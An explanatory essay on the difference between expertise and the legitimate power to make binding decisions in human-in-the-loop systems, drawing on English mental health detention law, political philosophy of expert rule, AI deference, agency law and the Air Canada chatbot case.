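# Knowledge authority and consequence authority in human-in-the-loop systems

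## What the two kinds of authority are

A person has knowledge authority in a decision when their expertise, evidence or access to the facts gives them standing to be believed about what is true or what would work. A person has consequence authority when they have the legitimate power to make an action permitted, required or final for others, and they may have this power even if someone else knows more about the matter. The binding act is the step that uses this power to change a person's rights, duties, money, liberty or safety, and every step before it is advice.

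The distinction matters for human-in-the-loop systems, in which an automated system's output passes through a person before or while it takes effect. Some laws now require a person in the loop, but that requirement means little until we know which kind of authority the person has.

Both names are working labels rather than established terms. The distinction they describe is old and is easiest to see in a case without a computer.

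### Detention under the Mental Health Act

In England and Wales, a hospital may hold a person with a mental disorder against their will. The law divides the steps that lead to this between doctors and another professional, often a social worker.

The doctors supply the medical opinion. Under the *Mental Health Act 1983* (1983), an application for admission must rest on written recommendations from two registered medical practitioners. For admission for assessment, which allows up to 28 days in hospital, each doctor must state that the patient's disorder is of a nature or degree that warrants detention for at least a limited period, and that the patient ought to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect others. For admission for treatment, the doctors must also explain why the patient cannot get the treatment without detention, and whether there are other ways of dealing with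 the patient.

None of this detains anyone without an application, which comes from an approved mental health professional (AMHP), acting on behalf of a local authority, or from the patient's nearest relative. The *Mental Health Act 1983* originally gave the duty to apply to an "approved social worker"; amendments that took effect in November 2008 introduced the present title. The Department of Health's *Applications for detention in hospital* (2026), a chapter of the Act's Code of Practice for England, treats the AMHP as usually the better applicant, because AMHPs have the training and know the law and the local services, and because a relative who applies may damage their relationship with the patient.

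The usual sequence is this:

1. A local authority with reason to think that an application may be necessary arranges for an AMHP to consider the case. The nearest relative can require it to do so.
2. Two doctors examine the patient and write their recommendations. Where possible at least one of them sees the patient together with the AMHP, and both should discuss the case with the AMHP.
3. The AMHP interviews the patient and considers alternatives, such as a crisis team, a crisis house, or admission with the patient's consent.
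4. The AMHP decides. Under section 13 of the *Mental Health Act 1983*, AMHPs who conclude that an application ought to be made, and that it falls to them to make it, must make it. If the nearest relative asked for the case to be considered and the AMHP decides against applying, the AMHP must give the relative written reasons.
5. The completed application authorises the AMHP, or someone the AMHP chooses, to take the patient to hospital, normally within 14 days of the last medical examination. It also authorises the hospital's managers to detain the patient there.

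The application is the binding act. Under one provision, the hospital managers may act on an application that appears to be in order without further proof of any fact or opinion stated in it, so nobody has to argue the diagnosis again at admission. A tribunal may discharge the patient later.

The Department of Health chapter explains that the decision is not left to the doctors because the AMHP decides independently whether there are alternatives to detention, with a social perspective and a preference for the least restrictive option. Neither the local authority nor anyone else may tell an AMHP whether to apply. Whether a patient is ill is a different question from whether the patient should lose their liberty, which depends partly on who is at home, what the patient wants and which services have room at the time. The Masked AMHP (2017), a practitioner's blog and so not a neutral source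 on the role's value, calls the role "a check on unimpeded decision making by medics". But the point doesn't depend on the blogger's opinion, because the blog also quotes a passage of the Code under which an AMHP has no obligation to apply just because a patient meets the statutory criteria. The duty to apply arises only once the AMHP has concluded that an application is right.

The AMHP also has knowledge authority, about the law and the alternatives to detention. The doctors can prevent a detention by withholding their recommendations, but they cannot bring one about. This arrangement is a form of separation of duties, a rule that no single person or system may both propose and approve the same action.

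In a case of urgent necessity, an AMHP or the nearest relative can apply with only one doctor's recommendation, so two people still have to agree. If practicable, the doctor should be one who already knows the patient. The application's authority lapses after 72 hours unless the managers receive a second recommendation in that time. LSCFT, an NHS trust, notes that relatives very rarely make such applications.

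Two holding powers over patients already in hospital require no applicant. The doctor or approved clinician in charge of an in-patient's treatment can hold the patient for 72 hours by sending the managers a written report that an application ought to be made. If no such clinician can come at once, a nurse of a prescribed class can hold for up to six hours a patient who is receiving treatment for mental disorder, by recording in writing that the patient's condition makes this necessary. If the clinician then makes a report, the 72 hours run from the nurse's record. During these hours one person both judges the facts and binds the patient, which Parliament accepted for a short time while others start the ordinary decision process.

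Parliament has since rewritten parts of the scheme, but the division between recommending and applying would remain. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025), which received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, doctors would have to find that serious harm may come to the patient or someone else without detention or treatment. A nominated person would take over the nearest relative's functions. Before applying for admission for treatment, the AMHP would have to consult the nominated person, unless this was impracticable or would cause unreasonable delay. If the nominated person objected, the AMHP could go ahead only with a report certifying that the patient would otherwise be likely to act dangerously. The first period of detention for treatment would fall to three months.

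Most of the 2025 Act is not yet in force. The few sections that took effect on 18 February 2026 concern other matters, such as conditions on patients after discharge, and Ruck Keene (2026), in *MH Bill updated Keeling Schedule*, knew of no time-frame for the rest. The changes above were still prospective in the official text of June 2026. *The Mental Health Act 2025*, a briefing by the law firm Hempsons, mentions a suggestion that full implementation could take up to ten years. Camden Council reminds its practitioners that they must keep working under the 1983 Act and the existing Code until the changes take effect.

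### Older names for the distinction

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished theoretical authorities, whose statements give others a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives give others a reason to act. Knowledge authority and consequence authority roughly follow the same distinction.

Another common pair of names is "an authority" and "in authority". In *Computer says no*, a doctoral thesis on digital authority, Weggemans (2025) distinguishes being "an authority" in some field of knowledge from being "in authority", which means holding a position with a formal right to make decisions about other people's behaviour.

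In Max Weber's rational-legal authority, people obey an official because rules attach power to the office, and the next holder gets the same power. Office is a common source of consequence authority, but a parent has it without holding an office.

The Romans also distinguished two kinds of authority, and their example shows how the line between the two can blur. Magistrates held *potestas*, the right to issue enforceable commands. The Senate had only *auctoritas*, which let it advise but not command, yet its advice often became public policy. Weggemans cites the historian Theodor Mommsen's description of such advice as "more than advice and less than command". In modern terms, formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the outcome of the decision. The Senate had a great deal of real authority over matters on which it could not issue orders.

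Weggemans also sees authority as a relation that exists only while others accept it, and objects to talk of it as something a person possesses. The objection seems right about knowledge authority, which disappears when nobody listens. It applies less well to the AMHP, because the hospital's managers may act on the AMHP's application whatever the patient's family or the ward staff think of the AMHP.

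### The four combinations

A person may have both kinds of authority over a matter, either one alone, or neither.

| | Consequence authority | No consequence authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge authority** | A driving examiner watches a candidate drive, then passes or fails them. | A mechanic finds that the brakes are worn, but needs the owner's permission to replace them. |
| **No knowledge authority** | A manager approves the purchase of specialist software that she could not assess herself. | A passenger on a stopped train guesses at the fault. |

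A person has knowledge authority or consequence authority only in relation to a particular question and a particular act. For example, a mechanic who owns a garage needs the customer's permission to work on a car's brakes, but has both kinds of authority over whether an apprentice is ready to use the lift.

The manager's position is sometimes a defect, but more often she has it because her organisation has given her a decision right, which is the assignment of a class of decisions, such as purchases for her department, to a named role. She can delegate part of that authority, which means granting it to another person or system within stated limits, for example by letting a deputy approve anything under £500. Neither the decision right nor the delegation makes anyone an expert on software. Whether expertise should confer the right to decide is a separate question, and there are serious arguments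 that it should not.

### Three forms of human involvement

Older accounts of the human in the loop describe the operator's tasks. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), for example, describes the human operator as a crucial component of an automated control process, responsible for supervision, exceptions, optimisation and maintenance. This description doesn't specify how far the operator can affect the result.

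*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts arrangements on this basis. It uses the oracle machine from the theory of computation, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source, in this case the human, and continue with the answer. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs. The human can also write an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output, but a halt does not count as one of the different outputs. This gives three forms, which the paper illustrates with a program that plans a driver's route.

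In trivial monitoring, the machine takes no meaningful input from the person while it computes, so if the computation runs to the end, its output is the same whoever is watching. For example, a driver enters a start and a destination, the program presents one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.

An endpoint action involves exactly one real question, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. For example, a navigation program offers the fastest route, the most fuel-efficient one and perhaps one with plenty of fuel stations, and the driver picks.

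An involved interaction has more than one real question, and there may be no fixed limit on how many. For example, the driver types that they want to visit their sibling. The program asks when they want to go, who is going with them and what they are carrying, and it may end by suggesting the train or a different day.

Let *x* be the case, *h* the machine's computation and *f* the human's judgement. In monitoring, the output is either *h(x)* or nothing. In an endpoint action, the output is *f(h(x))*, which computer scientists call a many-one reduction. In an involved interaction, the machine queries *f* repeatedly, and each answer can change the next query. This is a Turing reduction.

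Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where reliability matters, because it gives the human more chances to bring in values and to catch a fault before the final output. It also makes the system less predictable, since every real question adds branches to what the system might do. This argument concerns what the structure makes possible and is not evidence of how tired or hurried people use those chances. A person who approves everything without thinking contributes no more when asked ten questions than when asked one.

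In this scheme, "trivial" describes the human's contribution to the computation, not its importance, and the paper acknowledges that a gatekeeper at the end of a process may play a crucial safety role. The form of involvement also does not settle who has consequence authority. Suppose one payment system sends money after an hour unless a clerk halts it, and another sends nothing until a clerk approves. Both are trivial monitoring, since the clerk cannot change the amount or the payee. But the first clerk has only stop power, the authority to block an action without authority to order a different one, while the second decides whether any payment becomes permitted at all. If both clerks fell asleep, the first system would send every payment and the second would send none.

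The form of involvement also limits how a person can override the system, that is, decide to depart from what it recommends. A monitor can only stop a recommendation, whereas someone in an involved interaction can steer towards something else. But even someone who is heavily involved may have no consequence authority. An analyst can shape every paragraph of a credit report with a language model and still have no say in whether the bank makes the loan.

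### Where a recommendation ends and the binding act begins

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority as permission to turn a contribution or recommendation into a consequential decision or action. The paper is about research teams that mix people and AI systems, but the definition also applies outside science.

They also treat authority as specific to each action. Permission to propose does not include permission to approve, execute, redirect or stop. An AI system in the role of critic may find a flaw in a hypothesis but have no power to halt the work that depends on it. Who has authority can also change within a single project. In AutoResearchClaw, one of the systems they describe, AI agents may advance some stages on their own, but at designated checkpoints a human researcher decides whether the work proceeds.

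Suppose a council uses software to look for overpaid housing benefit. The software gives a claimant a high risk score and drafts a recommendation to suspend payment. A case officer reads the recommendation and clicks "confirm", and the payment system stops the payments. The score and the draft are advice, however accurate they are. The officer's click is the binding act because it changes what the claimant has to live on.

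Now suppose the council is short of staff and lets the software send the suspension directly, with the officer reviewing it a week later. The model, the wording and the officer are the same, but the binding act now happens when the software sends the instruction. The officer can only undo it after the claimant has gone a week without money.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out actions through tools as well as producing text or scores, so the gap between recommending an action and taking it can be very small. An agent that writes "this customer should get a refund" has made a recommendation. If it then calls a payment tool and the tool issues the refund, money has moved. Whether the agent had authority to move it depends on what someone with that authority had delegated, not on whether the call worked.

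The mental health case gives a fairly good test for finding the binding act in an unfamiliar system. The binding act is the step after which others may act without asking again. Hospital managers may rely on a completed application without reopening the medical opinion, and the council's payment system relies on the officer's click in the same way. If money stops because of a step, that step is the binding act, even if the screen labels it "review" or "recommendation".

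Finding that step identifies who has formal authority, but not how much of the decision was still open by then. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives appear can shape a decision without any right to approve it. They count human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or escalate it. A case officer who sees the risk score but never the claimant's file has the right to refuse a suspension but little basis for doing so.

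## Why knowing best does not by itself give the right to decide

It seems sensible to give a decision to whoever understands it best. Plato used this reasoning to argue that philosophers should rule, and political philosophers now use the term "epistocracy" for rule by those who know best. Most of the arguments about whether knowledge authority confers consequence authority come from the debate over epistocracy, though many apply equally to a hospital or an engineering firm.

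### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, lists the premises of the argument that Estlund attacks:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers than others do.
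3. Greater knowledge justifies giving a citizen political authority over those who know less.

The conclusion is that the citizens who know most should rule. Estlund accepts that political decisions can be better or worse, and that some people are better judges of them. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He rejects the premise that knowing better gives a person authority, because knowing what should be done does not settle who should decide.

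In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound, an online magazine, Estlund considered the principle that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce laws. Under that principle, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else if Catholic doctrine were true. Estlund finds this implausible, and no more plausible for economists. *On Bosses*, also in Cato Unbound, explains that a boss can sometimes justify their authority, but not by saying "because I know best", even if they do.

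Estlund thinks a satisfactory answer must be one that people could accept from any "qualified" point of view. He leaves the exact boundary open but excludes the crazy and the vicious, so a racist's objection to equal votes does not count. Many people who are simply mistaken still qualify. Estlund argues that even if the pope knew God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Any claim that one group is politically wiser than the rest will face similar doubts. University graduates, for example, may share an unmeasured bias that outweighs the benefit of their education. Estlund doesn't claim that they do, because his argument requires only that a reasonable person could suspect it.

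Knowledge still matters on this view, but as a feature of the procedure. Estlund's model is the jury trial. A jailer who is privately certain that a prisoner is innocent may not release him, even if the jury was wrong. The verdict binds the jailer partly because jury trials tend to reach correct verdicts. A verdict from a trial that convicted people at random would not bind him. Estlund argues that democracy has authority for a similar reason, because it does better than chance and is the most reliable procedure among those that all qualified points of view can accept.

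### Objections to the acceptability requirement

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Caplan replied that everything depends on who counts as reasonable. If views count as reasonable because they are popular, the requirement assumes the democracy it was supposed to defend. If popularity doesn't make a view reasonable, many of the public's views about economics may fail the test. Caplan asked how wrong a majority could be before it lost its claim to be the boss, which can't be answered with a theory that leaves open who counts as reasonable.

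Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, denies that the requirement rules out unequal political power, such as extra votes for the educated. He argues that the unmeasured traits that come with education might improve political judgement as easily as impair it. He still thinks expertise doesn't entail authority, but for a different reason. Who decides can change which options are available, and a mediocre choice from a good set may be better than the best choice from a poor one. For example, ward staff might cooperate with a rota they drew up themselves but resist a better-designed one that a consultant imposed.

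Another objection concerns Estlund's idea of normative consent, which holds that if it would be wrong for you to refuse consent to an authority, the authority binds you as if you had consented. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that this would commit people to whichever procedure gets the best results, which may not be democratic. It also acknowledges that some citizens could reject such a procedure from a qualified position, so the acceptability requirement again rules out giving experts authority.

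These are serious problems for the requirement as a theory of government. They weaken Estlund's original point less, since it is only that the argument for expert rule needs a premise linking knowledge to power and that the obvious candidates are bad. Someone can accept that point without accepting his account of what a good premise would be.

### Brennan's defence of expert rule

Brennan tries to do without the premise. He proposes an "anti-authority tenet", which says that if someone is ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies not giving them power over others. In a 2011 comment at Econlib, he explained that this tenet is about who should not have power, whereas the principle Estlund targets is about who should. An epistocrat who relies on Brennan's tenet therefore doesn't have to show that experts should be bosses.

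Brennan compares voters to jurors. If a jury ignores the trial and convicts anyway, he thinks that the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict and that the state may not enforce it, even if it happens to be correct. Voters also impose high-stakes decisions on people who cannot opt out, so he concludes that voters must be competent too, and he considers requiring people to pass an exam before voting.

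Brennan grants for the sake of argument that such an exam would violate Estlund's requirement, since reasonable people will disagree about where to set the pass mark. But they can also disagree about the voting age, and excluding a clever seventeen-year-old is a fairly small injustice. Enforcing the verdicts of juries that everyone knows to be incompetent would be a much larger one. Brennan thinks an exam resembles the voting age and universal suffrage resembles the incompetent juries, so he prefers the exam as the lesser injustice.

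Brennan also admits that a governing party might use the exam to disenfranchise its opponents, and that he can only speculate about how well it would work. He suggests trying it in one American state first. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* defends unrestricted suffrage by arguing that restricting it cannot guarantee a competent decision. I don't think this settles the matter, since Brennan only needs restriction to improve decisions. But he has no direct evidence that it would.

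His distinction is useful even to people who dislike the exam. Competence can be a condition of holding consequence authority without being its source. A crane licence keeps unqualified people out of the cab, but it doesn't entitle a licensed driver to lift a load after the site manager has stopped work.

### When expertise could create a duty to obey

In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) also rejects expert rule, but without relying on Estlund's requirement. He distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The expertise-obedience claim is that others have a duty to obey an expert because she is an expert. The expertise-office claim is that expertise is the proper basis for appointing people to offices whose authority rests on other grounds.

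Suppose a port needs one harbour master so that ships don't collide. Ewa is the port's best navigator, but the board mistakenly appoints Liam. Captains must still follow Liam's directions and not Ewa's, because the authority belongs to the office and exists to coordinate the ships. Ewa may have a complaint about the appointment, but she has no authority over the ships.

Viehoff doubts that experts such as Ewa deserve obedience as a mark of respect for their knowledge, since people could respect them by listening carefully or giving them trophies. The better argument for obeying experts is that it compensates for one's own unreliability. People have reason to do what morality requires of them, and if someone else judges more reliably what that is, they can do it by following her directions. In Viehoff's example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board cannot perform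 the resuscitation himself but can direct another passenger through it. That other passenger ought to follow the doctor's orders because the doctor gave them.

This argument works only if the person who obeys can tell who the expert is. Viehoff calls this the identifiability condition. He gives no figures, but some illustrative ones show how it works. Suppose that someone has to answer a yes-or-no question and would be right 70% of the time alone. A true expert is right 90% of the time, and a false expert, who is only guessing, 50%. Let *p* be the chance of picking the true expert. Someone who always follows the person they pick will be right with probability

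0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.4*p*

This is greater than 0.7 only if *p* is greater than 0.5.

| Chance of picking the true expert | Accuracy when deferring | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 74% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 70% |

Deferring can make decisions worse even when a true expert is present. The more competent a person is, the more reliably they must be able to identify the expert before deferring helps. Someone who would be right 85% of the time alone should defer only if they can pick the true expert more than 87.5% of the time.

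Viehoff's condition is stricter. It requires people to be better, and usually quite a bit better, at identifying the authority than at judging the question themselves. In the table, someone who picks the authority correctly only 60% of the time still gains, because even a guesser is right half the time. Viehoff's condition fits cases in which following the wrong person always leads to the wrong answer. In this example, people would then need to pick correctly more than 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 78%, of the time to gain.

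Experts are easier to identify in some subjects than in others. People who can't make shoes can still tell whether their shoes fit, so they can judge a shoemaker by results. Patients can also compare doctors' success rates. Viehoff thinks moral expertise is different, because people can check someone's past moral judgements only against their own. People who disagree about morality will therefore pick different moral experts. But a government has to bind nearly everyone, so its subjects would have to agree on the same expert, and they probably won't in a society with many moral outlooks. Viehoff therefore rejects the expertise-obedience claim for politics.

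People can also follow an expert without recognising her as one. A child obeys a parent because of the parent's role, and benefits if the parent knows better. But authority brings rewards, so people have an incentive to acquire its outward marks without the expertise, and those who obey them cannot tell. Viehoff argues that in politics there is normally no third party to correct this. Many organisations do have one. A hospital, for example, can check who is wearing the consultant's badge, so Viehoff's objection has less force there.

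Viehoff is more sympathetic to a weak form of the expertise-office claim, on which expertise can count in favour of appointing someone. He denies that experts have a right to office, or that there are generally conclusive reasons to appoint them. When an expert is appointed to an office, only the people making the appointment have to identify her. The captains benefit from a good harbour master even if they couldn't have told that she was better than the other candidates. Viehoff adds that people who write rules for filling an office should be careful about listing qualifications, because the problems of the next few decades may call for different ones.

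### Whether expertise can ever ground authority

Joseph Raz gives expertise a larger role in his "service conception" of authority, which Peter (2019) describes in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*. On this view, a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them act on reasons that already apply to them. The central test is the normal justification thesis, on which, roughly, one person has authority over another if the second would comply better with those reasons by following the first's directives than by relying on their own judgement. The directive then gives the second person a pre-emptive reason, which replaces their own weighing of the case rather than adding to it.

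Peter thinks legitimate authority requires expertise, or at least a readiness to defer to it. Suppose a flight attendant panics during an emergency and yells random instructions that happen to get everyone off the plane. In Peter's view, the attendant still has no legitimate authority, because he does not know what he is doing.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that this confuses good advice with authority. Suppose a financial expert tells you how to save for retirement, and you would do best by treating her word as binding. She still has no authority over you. Darwall argues that nobody can give you a pre-emptive reason without the standing to hold you accountable, and you aren't accountable to your financial adviser for your pension. In 2010 Raz partly agreed. He said that expertise is not sufficient for practical authority and matters to it only in combination with other considerations,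 such as a need for coordination.

Darwall and Peter disagree about whether expertise can be a ground of authority at all. Darwall thinks it is the wrong kind of ground, because people are not accountable to experts. Peter replies that people hold themselves accountable for their beliefs as well as their actions. Someone who ignores readily available evidence can accept that they deserve blame. If some truths are about what a person ought to do, the person can also deserve blame for acting against them.

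Peter argues that the financial expert has no authority because a directive must activate a reason that already exists in a dormant form. Drivers always have a reason to stop if a pedestrian starts to cross, and a pedestrian who steps into the road activates it. Similarly, drivers have a reason to keep to the same side as each other, and a rule to drive on the left activates it. The retirement advice activates no such reason, because people have no general reason to do whatever experts advise.

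The driving example is weaker than Peter needs, because choosing a side of the road takes no expertise and a coin toss could settle it. An evacuation is a better case for her conclusion, because the passengers have a reason to move together and also need someone who knows which doors are safe to open.

Peter thinks authority can be legitimate without expertise. On abortion or climate policy, the facts are hard to establish and people reasonably disagree about values, so expertise often cannot settle the decision. People can still agree on a procedure, as when two parties to a dispute appoint an arbitrator, and hold each other to the result without believing that it shows who was right.

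### Reasons for separation inside organisations

The arguments about political rule don't automatically apply to a company, because a company is not a state and its staff can usually leave. There are five more practical reasons for separating expertise from the power to decide, and each has limits.

The right to decide can come from the consent of the person affected. Estlund thinks a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Even a surgeon who is certain that an operation would fix a patient's knee may not operate if the patient refuses. But consent can't settle what to do with an unconscious patient, and it works badly for decisions that affect many people at once. If a council is deciding whether to close a cracked bridge, one resident's agreement does not bind her neighbours.

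The bridge example also shows why a diagnosis may not settle a decision. An engineer can estimate the chance that the bridge will fail under a heavy lorry. But closing it might add twenty minutes to every ambulance journey, and the engineer's training doesn't determine how much risk to drivers would justify that delay. Viehoff makes a similar point about the doctor on the plane, whose orders bind the other passenger only if that passenger already has a reason to save the patient. This argument for a separate decision-maker no longer applies if someone with authority has already made the trade-off. If the council has ruled that any bridge above a certain level of risk must close, the engineer's estimate is enough to settle whether it closes, and requiring a second person to decide mainly adds delay. Viehoff allows that a government's chief scientist might have authority of this kind if citizens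 had already imposed on themselves a duty to minimise the spread of disease.

Perhaps the most familiar reason is that the expert may have a conflict of interest. If the firm that inspects the bridge would also be paid to repair it, someone else should approve the repair. But this helps only if that person's conflict of interest is no worse. A councillor who faces an election next month may want the bridge to stay open whatever the engineer finds. An inspector with nothing to gain from either answer could be safer than the firm or the councillor.

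Experts also tend to know only part of a case. The engineer knows about the steel but perhaps not that the only other road floods every winter. In the mental health case, the professional who decides whether to apply for detention may know of a crisis house that the doctors had not considered. This is a good reason to give the decision to someone who can collect the missing parts, but not to someone who knows only what the engineer has told them. That person would have less information than the engineer, and passing it along takes time and loses detail. The missing parts also don't matter when the expert's part is enough to settle the decision, as the flooding would not matter if the bridge were going to fall tonight.

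Finally, someone has to answer for the result. The people cut off by the closure need a person who can explain it and has the power to change it. This fits Darwall's view that authority depends on accountability, but it doesn't show that this person must be someone other than the expert. If Peter is right that people can be accountable for their beliefs, an engineer can answer for a careless report, and she could also answer for the closure if the council gave her power over it. Naming a separate person who had no real chance to decide otherwise would give residents someone to blame without improving the decision.

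Sometimes none of the five reasons applies. Suppose a qualified electrician finds an exposed live cable, and a standing rule requires her to switch off the supply. Nobody's consent is missing, the rule has settled the trade-off, she gains nothing by it, no other facts matter, and she can answer for what she did. Making her wait for a manager's approval would be hard to defend.

### Whether a more reliable AI system gains a claim to deference

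An AI system can be more accurate than every person in an organisation and still hold no position of authority there. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems could count as "artificial epistemic authorities". Roughly, such a system is much better placed than its user to find the truth in some domain, and the user correctly recognises that it can help.

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that an AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for this view is that if a system has a track record of being reliably better than the user, mixing in the user's own judgement will tend to make the result less accurate.

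Lange rejects this view. The system may have missed something that the user knows, and its general success may lead the user to assume that it hasn't. It also shows none of the hesitation that might warn someone about a human expert. And if it gives an answer without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasoning in its favour is left with no reasons at all. He proposes that users treat the output as strong evidence to combine with their own. In practice they should defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

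- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this as a case for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values, since somebody has to notice when one of these situations arises. The argument is philosophical and includes no experiment on whether users who follow the rule do better. The exception for the user's own reasons seems the riskiest. Suppose a radiologist is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a system is right 90% of the time. If the radiologist finds a reason to overrule the system every time they disagree, the final answers will be right 80% of the time, the same as without the system. The exception makes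 more sense for specific facts, such as an old injury missing from the system's data.

Viehoff's identifiability condition applies here too. A user may know that a system is excellent in general without knowing whether it is excellent on the case in front of them. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time inside its validated domain and 60% of the time outside it, while the user is right 80% of the time in both. If the user cannot tell which cases fall inside the domain, always deferring produces more correct decisions than never deferring only when more than about 57% of cases do.

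Lange thought in 2025 that few existing systems would easily qualify as epistemic authorities, though some narrow medical imaging systems came close. His standard includes a way to keep checking reliability and a way for users to tell when they should stop deferring, so a more capable model doesn't meet it just by scoring higher.

If a system does meet them, its users should usually believe its conclusions, and ignoring those conclusions without a reason would be a mistake. This deference is different from a duty to obey the system, because it concerns what people believe rather than what they must do. Either can occur without the other. A patient can accept that a system is almost certainly right about her tumour and still refuse the surgery it recommends, without being irrational or disobedient. Estlund's jailer, by contrast, must keep the prisoner locked up even though he believes the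 verdict is false.

The strongest case that people ought to obey an AI system would follow Peter's account of authority. Imagine a fire system that tracks smoke through a tower block and directs each floor to a staircase. Residents already have a reason to coordinate, the system has information about the smoke that they lack, and everyone is safer if they all follow its instructions. They might well be obliged to do so. But the building's managers had to put the system in charge of the evacuation, and they can take it out of service. Its accuracy was a good reason to give it the job, just as Ewa's skill was a good reason to make her harbour master.

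## Finding the source of the power to bind

The managers of a tower block can put a fire system in charge of an evacuation only if they have authority over the evacuation themselves. Anyone who sets up or judges a human-in-the-loop system therefore needs to find out where the power to bind comes from before choosing who should use it.

### Tracing the power

The search has five steps:

1. Name the binding act. It should be an event with a date and a time, such as "the payment system stops this tenant's housing benefit".
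2. Name everyone whose position the act changes. If a council pays the benefit straight to a landlord, stopping it affects the landlord as well as the tenant.
3. Trace the power to its source, which will usually be a statute, a contract, a delegation within an organisation or the consent of the person affected.
4. Ask whether the holder may delegate the power, and to whom.
5. Record the limits, such as the largest sum, the conditions that must hold first, how long the act lasts and who can reverse it.

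The third step often involves tracing a series of grants. A company's constitution gives power to its board, the board gives a director a budget, and the director lets a manager spend part of it. A deputy who may approve purchases under £500 has that power only if every earlier grant was valid. Access to the purchasing system doesn't prove that those grants were valid. Similarly, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

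Lawyers start from the presumption that someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on unless the original grant allows it. The deputy's own power to place orders under £500 therefore doesn't by itself entitle him to let an AI agent place them. A person may also be able to delegate one part of a job but not another. An approved mental health professional may choose someone else to take a patient to hospital, but may not let a colleague who lacks the approval decide whether to apply for detention.

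Some acts that hurt people need no special power. A bank can refuse a loan because nobody has a general right to borrow from it. In such cases the law mostly controls how the organisation reaches its decision, and anyone looking for the source of its power will find duties rather than a grant of power.

### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law determines when one person, the agent, can bind another, the principal, in dealings with outsiders. A legal agent is a human or an organisation such as a company, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense.

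An agent has actual authority when the principal has granted it. The grant may be express, as in a letter that lets a buyer spend up to £10,000, or implied, as when a company hires a shop manager without mentioning that the job includes ordering stock. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led the outsider to believe. If a company presents its buyer to suppliers as head of purchasing, and a supplier who doesn't know about the limit accepts an order for £15,000, the company will probably have to pay, though it can discipline the buyer afterwards.

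The appearance of authority has to come from the principal. A stranger cannot bind the company by claiming to work for it, and a supplier who knew about the £10,000 limit could not rely on the buyer's title.

The leading English case is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1964. A director acted as a property company's managing director, although the board had never appointed him. The board knew this and let him continue. When he hired a firm of architects, the company had to pay their fees.

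This rule seems fair, because outsiders cannot read a company's internal delegations, whereas the company can tell them about a limit or remove someone who ignores it. But it means that even a clear internal limit does not always determine what the organisation owes. The rule has less force against public bodies. If Parliament never gave a council a power, the council generally cannot gain it by letting an official act as if the council had it.

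A firm that supplies software can also be an agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed in July 2024. The claim was that the vendor of an AI screening tool, rather than the tool itself, had acted as the employer's agent. The court had not yet decided whether this was true.

### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer for what its chatbot told him, although Air Canada never meant to let the chatbot change its refund policy. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply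 linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and did not get the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

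The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave him misleading information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, based on the difference between the full and reduced fares, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

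The tribunal therefore compensated Moffatt for a misleading statement and did not enforce the chatbot's answer as a promise. Either remedy would have given him about the same amount, but the results could differ if a chatbot offered someone a new car for £1. A court that enforced the offer would make the dealer sell the car at that price, while a court that compensated the customer for relying on it might award only the cost of travelling to the showroom.

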